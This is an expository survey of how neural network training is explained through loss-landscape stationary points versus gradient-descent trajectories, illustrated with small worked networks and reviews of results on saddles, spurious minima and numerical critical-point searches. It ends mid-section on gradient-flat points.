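# Explaining neural network learning: stationary points of the loss landscape versus training trajectories

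## Stationary points, training paths and the questions they answer

A neural network turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. This works far better than older mathematics gave reason to expect, and two lines of research try to explain why. One treats the network's error as a fixed surface over all possible weights and studies its shape, especially the points where the slope is zero. The other follows the route that a training method takes across the surface.

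### Loss, gradient and curvature

A loss function measures how far one output is from the right answer, for instance by squaring the difference. The training loss is the average of this measure over all the training examples. When the data and the design of the network are fixed, the training loss depends only on the weights, and this function of the weights is called the loss landscape. It has as many dimensions as the network has weights, so any picture of it with hills and valleys shows only a low-dimensional slice.

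The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each weight, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly steps the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the step size, also known as the learning rate. Computing the exact gradient requires a calculation for every training example, of which there may be millions. Stochastic gradient descent therefore uses a small random batch at each step, whose gradient equals the true one on average. In *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2025) use a simple bowl-shaped loss to illustrate that if the step size stays constant and the noise in the gradient estimates does not fade, the weights keep wandering around the minimum. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights w move along a smooth curve with dw/dt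 = −∇L(w), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss L. No real training run follows gradient flow exactly, but calculus applies to it directly. The sequence of weight settings that a run passes through is its trajectory, or path.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights where the gradient of the loss is zero. Gradient descent that starts at one stays there, and if gradient flow converges, it converges to a stationary point. People who study the loss landscape therefore begin by looking for these points.

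The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, helps distinguish the kinds of stationary point. Its eigenvalues give the curvature of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. If all the eigenvalues at a stationary point are positive, the loss rises in every direction and the point is a local minimum. If all are negative, it is a local maximum. If there are eigenvalues of both signs, the point is a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. When some eigenvalues are zero and the rest share a sign, the Hessian may not be enough to classify the point, and one has to look at higher derivatives.

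The index of a stationary point is the number or fraction of its Hessian's eigenvalues that are negative. A strict saddle is a stationary point with at least one negative eigenvalue, a definition that also includes local maxima. A saddle with no negative eigenvalues is non-strict. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is higher than the lowest possible loss. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at any given setting of the weights, stationary or not.

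### A network with two weights

All of this fits in a network small enough to solve by hand. It multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. The only training example has input 1 and right answer 1. With half the squared error as the loss,

L = (ab − 1)² / 2

The slope in a is b(ab − 1) and the slope in b is a(ab − 1). Both are zero exactly when ab = 1 or when a and b are both zero. So the stationary points are the origin and the hyperbola ab = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative.

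The second derivative of the loss is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, and the mixed derivative is 2ab − 1. At the origin these are 0, 0 and −1, so the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1 and the origin is a strict saddle. The loss falls from 1/2 at the origin to zero at (1, 1) along the line a = b, and it rises away from the origin along a = −b.

On the hyperbola the loss is zero, so every point there is a global minimum. One eigenvalue is zero, for the direction along the curve, in which the loss does not change. The other, the sharpness, is a² + b². *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2022) traces such valleys of constant loss to symmetries of the network. Here, multiplying a by any nonzero number and dividing b by the same number keeps the product the same but can change the sharpness, which is 2 at (1, 1),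 just over 100 at (10, 0.1), and grows without limit further out. *Product-Stability* (2026) has the same result for any smooth loss that depends only on the product of two weights. The result matters in practice because gradient descent moves away from minima that are too sharp for its step size.

This loss has no spurious minima, and its one saddle is strict. It is still not convex (bowl-shaped), because the origin, halfway between the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1), has a loss of 1/2.

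The saddle and the minima also illustrate that, with squared error, negative curvature can come only from the network's errors on the training examples. Petersen and Zech split the Hessian into a term that never has negative eigenvalues and a term proportional to these errors. At a zero-loss solution, where the weights fit every training example, the second term is zero and there is no negative curvature. At the origin of the two-weight network, the first term is zero, so the saddle comes entirely from the second.

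So far nothing has moved. Under gradient flow the two weights obey

da/dt = b(1 − ab),  db/dt = a(1 − ab)

Multiply the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b, and the right-hand sides are equal. Hence a² − b² never changes along the path. (Larger networks have conserved quantities of their own.) A run that starts with both weights positive must end where its own value of a² − b² meets the positive branch of ab = 1, and there is exactly one such point. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give the formula for this network with any positive target. For a target of 1, and with h for the starting value of a² − b², the end point has

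a² = (h + √(h² + 4)) / 2,  b = 1/a

and its sharpness works out at √(h² + 4). Two runs show how much the start matters:

| Start (a, b) | Loss at start | a² − b² | End (a, b) | Loss at end | Sharpness at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.1) | 0.32 | 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) | 0 | 4.46 |
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.32 | 0.09 | (1.02, 0.98) | 0 | 2.00 |

Both starting points have the product 0.2, so both networks begin by computing 0.2x, with the same loss. After training, both compute x, but one solution is more than twice as sharp as the other. Sharpness depends on the weights, so two networks can compute the same function and differ in sharpness.

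The paths also differ in speed. The product ab grows at the rate (1 − ab)(a² + b²), which is initially nearly ten times faster from the lopsided start (2, 0.1) than from (0.5, 0.4). One step of ordinary gradient descent with η = 0.1 moves (2, 0.1) to (2.008, 0.26) and reduces the loss from 0.32 to about 0.11. The same step from (0.5, 0.4) reduces it only to about 0.29.

That growth rate also determines which starting points fail. The product keeps moving towards 1 unless a² + b² shrinks to zero, and since a² − b² is constant, this can happen only if a² = b². A run with a = b reaches a minimum if neither is zero, while a run with a = −b converges to the saddle at the origin. A starting point drawn at random from the plane has probability zero of lying on the line a = −b, so gradient flow reaches zero loss from almost every starting point.

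The conservation is only approximate when steps have finite size. Each step of gradient descent multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so the first step above changes it by 0.64%. Zhao and colleagues measured the corresponding drift in somewhat larger two-layer networks, with step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and found it small relative to the size of the weights.

### A third weight

Put one more weight in the chain and the loss becomes

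L = (abc − 1)² / 2

*Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2025) uses products of any number of weights as a test bed for theory, and this is the three-weight case. The minima now form the surface abc = 1. The loss expands to 1/2 − abc + (abc)²/2, whose lowest-order term after the constant is cubic, so every second derivative is zero at the origin. Moving from the origin along a = b = c > 0 lowers the loss, and moving the opposite way raises it. The origin is therefore still a saddle, but no longer a strict one, and the Hessian there can't be used to find a direction that lowers the loss.

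Any point where two of the three weights are zero is stationary, so the stationary points with a loss of 1/2 fill all three coordinate axes. At (a, 0, 0) the eigenvalues of the Hessian are a, −a and 0, so every point on the axes except the origin is a strict saddle.

This difference affects how long a path stays near the saddle. If gradient flow starts with all the weights at 0.01, the two-weight network takes about 4 units of time to reach weights of 0.5, because its weights grow exponentially near the saddle. The three-weight network takes about 98, because near the origin each weight grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size. Starting from 0.001 would add about 2 units to the first time and about 900 to the second. So even a correct guarantee that gradient descent eventually leaves a saddle can be of little practical use.

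### Three separate questions

Explanations of why neural networks learn tend to run together three things that the small examples keep apart.

*Why does training reach low loss?* Gradient descent has general guarantees when the loss is convex, but a neural network's loss usually isn't, so a run could in principle stop at a spurious minimum or stall near a saddle. For the two-weight network, a short algebraic proof shows that neither happens except from starts on one line. We don't have a list of stationary points for a network with billions of weights, as we do for the two-weight network.

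*Which solution does training reach?* Modern networks are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more weights than training examples. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Yaim Cooper that the zero-loss solutions of such networks usually form a continuous set whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. With one example, this set is a curve for two weights and a surface for three. All points in the set have the same training loss, so the loss alone doesn't explain why a run ends at one of them rather than another.

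*Why does that solution generalize?* A network generalizes well if it makes accurate predictions on data outside its training set. Training lowers the loss on examples the network has seen, but the goal is a low expected loss on new ones. Classical theory bounds the gap between these two losses, and the bounds depend roughly on the number of weights relative to the number of examples. Petersen and Zech explain that such bounds are void in the overparameterized case.

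In the two-weight network, this last question hardly matters because all the zero-loss solutions compute the same function, but that is not usually the case. For example, suppose a model with two inputs and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained on a single example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target output of 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (100, −99) all fit this example perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0) they give outputs of 1, 0 and 100, respectively. How well the model predicts on new inputs therefore depends on which solution training reaches.

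### What each approach holds fixed

Li and Ruan (2025), in *Gradient flow in the kernel learning problem*, call questions about stationary points "static" and questions about the training process "dynamic". Static analysis fixes the network, the data and the loss, and leaves out the starting point, the step size and the noise. Its results about the loss surface therefore hold for any training method. For the two-weight network, it gives the full list of stationary points, which explains most of why training reaches zero loss. It cannot explain why one run ended at (2.06, 0.49) and another at (1.02, 0.98), because both points have the same loss.

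Dynamic work fixes the training method and the starting point as well. It can then predict where a run ends, how long it takes and how the weights change along the way, but each result holds only for the method and starting points it covers, and most of the landscape is left out. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes an ambitious case for this approach, arguing that a "mechanics" of the learning process is emerging that should predict measurements on real networks from first principles, much as physics does.

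In practice, questions about stationary points and questions about training paths overlap. Li and Ruan expect that small perturbations will carry gradient descent away from saddles and shallow local minima, so that only the deep minima matter. They use this claim about paths to decide which features of the landscape deserve attention. Even for two-layer networks, they regard both kinds of question as largely open outside special cases such as infinite width.

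Under either approach, explaining generalization also requires a reason why the shape of the loss around a solution, or the path that led there, should favour functions that predict well on new data. The two-weight network provides no such reason, since its sharpest and flattest minima make identical predictions.

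## Proofs about where stationary points lie

Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary non-convex function is intractable in the worst case, and Blum and Rivest showed in 1992 that this holds even for training a very simple neural network. If training usually works, the losses that people minimize in practice must have some helpful structure. Researchers working on landscape proofs look for this structure in the stationary points. They hope to show that there are no spurious minima where training could get stuck and that every saddle has a direction in which the loss decreases.

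### Linear networks

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinearity, so its output is a product of matrices applied to the input. The two-weight and three-weight networks above are the smallest examples. Such a network can compute only linear functions, but its loss is not convex in the weights.

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, found all the stationary points for one hidden layer and squared error. Their network has n inputs, n outputs and a hidden layer of p units, with p no larger than n. It multiplies the input by a matrix B and then by a matrix A, so the overall matrix AB has rank at most p. Without that limit on the rank, ordinary least squares would give the best linear prediction. The covariance matrix of the least-squares predictions has eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ > … > λₙ, and its eigenvectors are the principal components. At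 a stationary point where A and B have full rank, the network makes the least-squares prediction and keeps only the part that lies along some p of the n components. Its error is

E = (sum of squares of the targets) − (sum of the λ's of the components it keeps)

Keeping the p largest gives the global minimum. Every other choice gives a saddle, and so does every stationary point of lower rank.

For example, a network might have to reproduce its three inputs through two hidden units, with eigenvalues 5, 3 and 1. The sum of squares is 9. Keeping the two strongest components leaves an error of 1, keeping the first and third leaves 3, and keeping the second and third leaves 5. The point with error 3 is a saddle because rotating the network's kept direction by an angle θ from the third component towards the missing second one changes the error to 3 − 2 sin²θ, which falls as θ moves away from zero.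 At the lower-rank points a hidden unit is unused, and giving it small weights along a missing component lowers the error, just as moving along a = b did from the origin of the two-weight network.

Baldi noted in a follow-up paper that the lower the error at a saddle, the fewer directions there are that reduce it. In the example, swapping either component for the strongest one lowers the error at the point with error 5, while only one swap lowers it at the point with error 3.

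All the global minima here compute the same function, because they differ only by an invertible matrix inserted between A and B. The landscape therefore determines which function training should find and how well that function generalizes. For a network that reproduces its inputs, the error on a new input depends only on the input's distance from the subspace of the first p components. For nonlinear networks with more weights than examples, we can't infer the learned function or its generalization from the landscape in this way.

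Baldi and Hornik asserted without proof that the main features of this landscape remain with more hidden layers. Kawaguchi (2016) proved this in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* for squared error, at any depth and with any layer widths. The proof assumes mild conditions on the data: no more outputs than inputs, data matrices of full rank, and distinct eigenvalues. Under these conditions, every local minimum is global and every other stationary point is a saddle. All the saddles are strict with one hidden layer, but some are not with two or more. The simplest example is the origin of the three-weight network.

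Kawaguchi also showed that a saddle has negative curvature if the product of all the weight matrices except the first and the last has the highest rank that the hidden widths allow. In the three-weight network, this condition means that the middle weight is not zero. The condition is not necessary, because every saddle of that network except the origin has negative curvature, including those where the middle weight is zero.

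Non-strict saddles make the proof harder, because we can't tell them from minima using the Hessian alone. The three-weight network shows one way around this. The origin has a loss of 1/2, and so does every point (a, 0, 0). Each of these points with nonzero a has a downhill direction, so there are points with a loss below 1/2 right next to it. Since a can be as small as we like, some of those lower points are arbitrarily close to the origin, which means the origin isn't a local minimum.

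Kawaguchi's theorem shows that deep linear networks with squared loss have no suboptimal minima. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends this result to any convex differentiable loss, including the cross-entropy loss common in classification, provided that the hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input layer or all at least as wide as the output layer. If the loss is convex but not differentiable, deep linear networks can have suboptimal minima. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write that the result is restricted to squared loss, which is true of Kawaguchi's theorem but not of the 2017 extension.

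### The spin-glass analogy

Practical networks are nonlinear, often because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to describe the landscape of such networks with results from statistical physics. They started from the fact that the output of a ReLU network is exactly a sum over all the routes from an input to the output. Each route contributes the value of its input times the product of the weights along it if every unit on the route is active, and zero otherwise.

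To turn this sum into a function that physicists had already analysed, they assumed the following:

- The input values on different routes are independent Gaussian random numbers. (In a real network, a great many routes start from the same input.)
- Every route is open with the same probability, whatever the input.
- A much smaller set of distinct weights could reproduce the network's predictions almost perfectly, and all combinations of these weights occur about equally often.
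- The sum of the squared weights is constant.

Up to constants, the loss then becomes

L(w) = Λ^(−(H−1)/2) × Σ X(i₁, …, i_H) w(i₁) ⋯ w(i_H)

where H is the number of layers of weights, Λ measures the size of the network and the X's are random Gaussian numbers. This is the energy of a spherical spin glass, a model of a magnet whose spins point in irregular directions.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had already worked out how many stationary points such a function has at each height and with each index. When Λ is large, there is a threshold at −ΛE, with E = 2√((H−1)/H). Stationary points above it are, with overwhelming probability, saddles with many negative eigenvalues. Those below it form layers. The lowest layer contains only minima, the next also contains saddles with one negative eigenvalue, the one above that adds saddles with two, and so on. A descending run should therefore pass the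 high saddles and stop below the threshold. Reaching the global minimum from there would take exponentially long, but Choromanska and colleagues argued that this doesn't matter, because the global minimum often overfits. In their experiments on small images of handwritten digits, the correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500.

They conjectured that stochastic gradient descent converges to the low band, and that the stationary points it finds there are local minima with good test error. Researchers came to repeat a different version informally, which is about the surface alone: stationary points with a poor loss almost always have a negative Hessian eigenvalue, so there are almost no poor minima and nearly all saddles are strict.

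The assumptions are the weak point of this argument. Kawaguchi pointed out that the reduced loss doesn't contain the target values, so it would be the same whatever the network had to learn. Kawaguchi dropped most of the assumptions and kept only the one that routes open at random, with equal probability and independently of the inputs and weights. Averaged over this randomness, the ReLU network's loss is the same as a deep linear network's, so the theorems about deep linear networks apply to it. But the averaging also removes the nonlinearity, which matters a lot because later proofs showed that real ReLU networks can have spurious minima.

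In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) extended the analogy beyond ReLUs, but they too described the original assumptions as very strong. According to Huang and Deng, as of late 2026 nobody has verified the independence and redundancy assumptions for practical architectures. The analogy is more useful for suggesting which properties to look for in a network than for showing that the network has them. The numerical searches in the next section test the analogy more directly.

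### What a landscape proof buys

Suppose that a loss has only strict saddles and no spurious minima, so every local minimum is global. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proves that if gradient descent starts at a random point, uses a small enough step size and converges, then with probability one it converges to a local minimum. Because that minimum is also global, training succeeds.

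In the two-weight network described earlier, gradient flow reaches the saddle only from the line a = −b, and a random starting point has probability zero of being on that line.

For a general strict saddle, the stable manifold theorem from dynamical systems shows that, near the saddle, the points that converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space, so they have zero volume. A run that starts far away could still land on that surface later. Lee and colleagues showed that the starting points of such runs also have zero volume, because for small enough steps, each step of gradient descent is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, and tracing the surface backwards through such maps gives only sets of zero volume.

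"Small enough" means a step size below 1/ℓ, where ℓ bounds how fast the gradient can change. This condition is hard to meet for neural networks. In the two-weight network, for example, the sharpness grows without limit, so no step size satisfies the condition on the whole plane. The original theorem also covers only countably many saddles, but those of neural networks tend to form continuous families, like the axes of the three-weight network. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) allows continuous families of saddles and requires the bound ℓ only within a region that the run never leaves. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends the conclusion to other training methods, such as mirror descent and updating one block of weights at a time.

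For linear networks, the condition that the run converges can also be proved. In *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018) used a quantity that gradient flow conserves, the matrix counterpart of a² − b² in the two-weight network. This quantity keeps the weights bounded, so the flow converges to some stationary point at any depth. For networks with one hidden layer, they proved that, for almost all training data, the flow converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks but could not prove it because of the non-strict saddles.

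These proofs don't establish how long training takes. A single strict saddle usually delays gradient descent only briefly. For the loss x² − y², only starts on the line y = 0 converge to the saddle. With a step size of 1/4, each step multiplies y by 1.5, so a run that starts a millionth of a unit from that line is one unit away after 35 steps. Starting a million times closer only roughly doubles the number of steps. Passing many saddles in a row can take far longer. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed a smooth function on which gradient descent, from ordinary random starts, passes close to d saddles before it reaches a minimum. While it leaves one saddle, it also moves closer to the set of points that converge to the next, so each escape takes a constant factor longer than the last, and the total time grows exponentially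 with d.

Adding a small random kick whenever the gradient is nearly zero solves this problem. Each escape in Du and colleagues' example then takes about equally long. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) explains why this works in general. The points from which gradient descent would stay stuck form a thin band around the saddle, so a random kick rarely lands in it. The number of steps then grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights.

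But the fast guarantee is only that a run reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero and no eigenvalue of the Hessian is much below zero. The origin of the three-weight network is such a point, with a loss of 1/2. For networks with two or more hidden layers, a run could meet the guarantee without having learned anything.

### Spurious minima in ReLU networks

A spurious minimum is easy to construct in a ReLU network with adjustable offsets (biases), however wide the network is. If the offsets of all the hidden units are so low that no unit is active on any training example, small changes to the hidden weights have no effect. If the output is also the best constant value, no small change to the network lowers the loss. Such "dead" minima may seem too artificial to matter for training, so the question is whether there are other spurious minima, and whether gradient descent ends up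 in them.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied a setting that should have been easy. A fixed "teacher" network sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length one. A "student" network of the same form is trained to match it, with Gaussian inputs and in effect unlimited data. The student could match the teacher perfectly by copying its weights, but a computer-assisted proof showed that the student's loss can have spurious minima for every k from 6 to 20, whatever the input dimension. In experiments, gradient descent often ended in these minima, more often in larger networks and far less often when the student had slightly more neurons than the teacher.

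*Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) describes several infinite families of spurious minima, partly in terms of their symmetry, and proves that adding a few neurons turns such minima into saddles. For one family, a single extra neuron is enough. The extra neuron adds new directions to the weight space, and the loss decreases along some of them.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) analyzed the same teacher-student problem more fully in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*. The loss depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them, so they replaced the weights with a small set of overlaps whose equations do not depend on the number of inputs. The spurious minima fall into families according to how many student neurons point away from the teacher directions they should match. The remaining neurons adjust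 to cancel the resulting error, and this keeps the reversed neurons in place. Each family has its own loss, so final losses cluster at a few discrete values. To solve the equations, the researchers assumed that all neurons within a group behave alike, which their simulations support but do not prove.

They also simulated gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with a teacher of 17 neurons. The table gives the share of runs that ended in each family:

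| Reversed neurons | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

With one extra neuron, the simplest traps disappear, but some with two or more reversed neurons survive. These exist only in the wider network and are not traps from the smaller network with an idle neuron added. The exact percentages call for some caution, because Huang and colleagues, in a separate comparison of training methods, give success rates of 64% and 78% for plain gradient descent with 18 and 19 student neurons. Extra width clearly helps in both sets of figures, but the size of the gain with two extra neurons is uncertain.

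With only two neurons, the student has no local minima other than global ones, at least under the conditions studied by Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*. They classified every stationary point for a two-neuron teacher whose weight vectors are at most 90 degrees apart, excluding points where either student vector is zero, because the loss is not differentiable there. Each stationary point is either a global minimum, where the student copies the teacher, or a strict saddle. At some saddles, both student vectors lie along the line midway between the teacher's two directions. At others, they tilt symmetrically to either side of the teacher's plane. Li and colleagues also proved that gradient flow reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. Neither their results nor Safran and Shamir's proof covers three, four or five neurons.

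All of these teacher-student results assume Gaussian inputs and a target that the network can represent exactly. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) instead analyzes finite training sets. Its first theorem covers most smooth nonlinearities, including sigmoid and tanh, and networks of any depth and width with at least two neurons in the last hidden layer. For typical inputs, if the number of input dimensions is small compared with the square root of the number of examples, the loss has spurious minima for some target outputs. A second theorem, which includes ReLUs, shows that such minima can exist even when the hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and that the targets that produce them fill a region of positive volume.

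So extra width does not remove all spurious minima in general, and any theorem that wide nonlinear networks have none would need further conditions on the data or the activation. Ding, Li and Sun proved that these minima exist, but not how often training finds them, which does change with width in the teacher-student problem.

### Neural collapse

Most landscape theorems are about the loss that training reaches, but in one case the stationary points also predict the network's internal features. In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho reported a pattern they named neural collapse, which appears in image classifiers when training continues after every training example is classified correctly. They studied the activations of the last hidden layer, the features the network uses to pick a class, in three architectures on seven datasets. The features of all the training images in a class converge to a single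 point, the class mean. The class means move as far apart as possible, at equal distances and equal angles. The output weights for each class line up with its mean, and the network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

The means of K classes, measured from their common centre, form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. The cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(K − 1), so the angle is about 96 degrees for ten classes.

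Zhihui Zhu and colleagues proved in 2021 that a simplified model has this collapsed arrangement at all its global minima. The model drops every layer below the last features and treats the features as free variables, one vector per training image. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared size of the features, output weights and biases. The proof assumes that every class has the same number of examples and that there are more feature dimensions than classes. Under the same assumptions, every stationary point that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle. Here the features can be predicted from the landscape alone, without knowing the training path, and the strict-saddle theorems explain why many different training methods should arrive at them.

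The proof works because the model is shallow. Its output is a matrix of weights times a matrix of features, which has the same form as a linear network with one hidden layer. In a real network the lower layers produce the features, and the model rests on the assumption that they can produce any features. That is plausible for a large network that can fit its training set in many ways, but it means the model doesn't include the inputs. Zhu and colleagues also saw collapse when they trained sufficiently wide networks on randomly labelled images. A network can't generalize from random labels, so collapse on the training set can't by itself explain good predictions on new images.

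### Cohen's objections

In 2018 Nadav Cohen, a theorist of deep learning, argued against trying to explain why deep networks train well by studying stationary points. He objected that deep networks have non-strict saddles, that landscape analysis mostly ignores choices known to affect training, such as initialization, and that adding redundant layers can speed up training even though it makes the landscape worse.

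Landscape work has only partly answered the point about non-strict saddles. Chitour and colleagues found a weaker condition than Kawaguchi's under which a saddle of a deep linear network has negative curvature, which narrows down where non-strict saddles can be. All the saddles covered by the complete classification for two ReLU neurons and by the model of neural collapse are strict, but both results concern shallow networks. For deep linear networks, the most successful response has been to analyse the training trajectory. Arora, Cohen, Golowich and Hu proved that training converges to a global minimum from suitable starting points, a result discussed in a later section.

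The recent ReLU results address the complaint about initialization more fully, but they do so by adding dynamics to the landscape. Huang and colleagues' equations give the loss levels at which runs can stop, but not the fraction of runs that reach the global minimum. With 17 neurons that fraction was 13%, a figure that came from simulations and depends on where the runs began. Changing the training method can also change the possible stopping points. If the method forces the student's weight vectors to stay perpendicular and of fixed length, the aligned neurons can no longer adjust their lengths to compensate for reversed ones, and the usual families of spurious minima cannot exist.

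Redundant layers are the hardest case for an approach based on stationary points alone, as the two-weight network shows. A model with a single weight w, trained on the same example, has the loss (w − 1)²/2, a convex bowl with one stationary point. Replacing w with the product ab adds nothing to what the model can compute, but it creates a saddle and a continuous curve of minima, which makes the problem harder by the standards of landscape analysis. Under gradient flow, though, w approaches 1 at the rate 1 − w, while ab approaches 1 at the rate (a² + b²)(1 − ab), so the redundant weight speeds up learning whenever a² + b² is greater than 1. With a step size of 0.1, one step from w = 0.2 reduces the loss from 0.32 to 0.26, compared with the earlier results of 0.11 from the start (2, 0.1) and 0.29 from (0.5, 0.4).

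In this toy case, giving the single weight a larger step size would produce the same acceleration. With many weights, the effect is more complex because an extra layer rescales different directions by different amounts, and these amounts change during training. The two starts share the same landscape and stationary points, but training from one is faster than training the convex model, and training from the other is slower.

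## Computer searches for stationary points

Nobody has a complete list of the stationary points of an ordinary nonlinear network, but a computer can search for them one at a time and record the loss and index at each. Training can't serve as the search, because gradient descent avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point. A sample of the points where training stops would contain no strict saddles, however many the surface had. The search needs a method that can converge to any point of zero gradient, whatever the curvature there.

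### Two ways to search

Newton's method approximates the gradient after a small step p as g + Hp, where g is the gradient at the current weights and H is the Hessian. It solves g + Hp = 0 for p, takes that step and repeats. Suppose the current weights are a distance d from a stationary point, along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. The gradient at the current weights is then about λd. Gradient descent with learning rate η moves by −ηλd, which is towards the stationary point if λ is positive and away from it if λ is negative. Newton's method in effect divides the gradient by λ and moves by −d, which is towards the stationary point in both cases.

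In the two-weight network, a Newton step from (0.2, 0.1) moves to about (−0.009, −0.004), almost exactly on the saddle at the origin, and the loss rises from 0.48 to 0.50. A gradient descent step from the same point with η = 0.1 moves to (0.21, 0.12), farther from the saddle.

The other method, gradient-norm minimization, runs gradient descent on a new function,

G(w) = ½ |∇L(w)|²

One way to find stationary points of the loss L is to minimize G = ½‖∇L‖², which is zero at every stationary point and positive everywhere else. Saddles and maxima of L are therefore minima of G. The gradient of G is H∇L, where H is the Hessian of L, and a program can compute this product without writing out the whole Hessian. Chemical physicists proposed this method in 1972, and two groups reinvented it in 2000. Both times, critics pointed out that G can also have minima where the gradient of L is not zero.

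### Index and loss

Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, used Newton's method to test a prediction from physics. Bray and Dean (2007) had studied random Gaussian functions of many variables, which are closely related to the spin-glass energy described earlier. They found that the stationary points of these functions lie close to a single curve, along which the fraction of negative eigenvalues rises with the function's value. The probability of a stationary point well off the curve falls exponentially with the number of variables. Since all the eigenvalues at a minimum must be positive, a stationary point where the function's value is high is extremely unlikely to be a minimum.

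Dauphin and colleagues looked for the same curve in small networks trained on shrunken versions of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half starting from weights saved during training, with a little random noise added, and half from random weights. For CIFAR-10 they started from 100 networks trained for different lengths of time. In both cases the points they found lay along a rising curve, with few negative eigenvalues at low loss and many at high loss.

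Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, made the prediction more specific. They approximated the distribution of the Hessian's eigenvalues under simplifying assumptions and used it to predict that, for stationary points of small index, the number of negative eigenvalues grows like the 3/2 power of the loss. In simulations, they found stationary points by minimizing the gradient norm, and the results supported this prediction.

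People read these results as evidence against local minima with high loss. A local minimum has index zero, so if points with an index near zero occur only at low loss, gradient descent can stop only at low loss. A few hundred points could not rule out rare exceptions, but the curve agreed with the theory and seemed to explain why training works. The argument assumes that the points were stationary.

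### A test with known answers

In *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder*, Frye, Wadia and colleagues (2019) checked the search methods on a network whose stationary points are all known from Baldi and Hornik's theorem. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, and this one had 16 inputs, a hidden layer of four units and no nonlinearity. Each stationary point corresponds to a choice of at most four of the 16 principal components. If points that give the same function are counted as one, the loss has one minimum and 2,516 saddles.

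They ran 150 searches with each of two versions of Newton's method and 150 with gradient-norm minimization. All three methods found stationary points with the right loss and index. Newton-MR, a version of Newton's method that shortens its steps when necessary to make the gradient smaller, performed best. Gradient-norm minimization got stuck in 62.7% of its runs, and its successful runs took about a hundred times as many steps as Newton's method.

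A computer almost never reaches a gradient of exactly zero, so a search needs a cutoff. Frye and colleagues accepted a point if the squared length of the gradient was below 10⁻¹⁰. With Pennington and Bahri's cutoff of 10⁻⁶, the loss and index were noticeably wrong, but the curve of index against loss kept its overall shape. It also kept that shape when Frye and colleagues skipped the search and plotted weights taken straight from the training runs. So a rising curve is not evidence that the points on it are stationary.

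The searches also sampled saddles unevenly, favouring the low-loss saddles that keep the strongest components and a few others that depended on which training run supplied the starting weights. Choosing starting weights evenly over training time, as Dauphin and colleagues had done for half of their MNIST searches, made the sample more uneven than choosing them evenly by loss. Adding moderate noise helped a little.

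### Gradient-flat points

The methods that worked on the linear autoencoder mostly failed on a nonlinear one trained on the same data. On the linear network, Newton-MR converged slowly and then suddenly sped up, as the theory predicts near a stationary point. On the nonlinear network, no run showed this speedup, and the final gradients were many orders of magnitude larger. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, attributed much of the failure to what they call gradient-flat points.

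The kernel of the Hessian is the set of directions that it multiplies to zero. If the weights move a short way in such a direction, the gradient hardly changes. A gradient-flat point is one where the gradient itself lies in the kernel:

H∇L = 0

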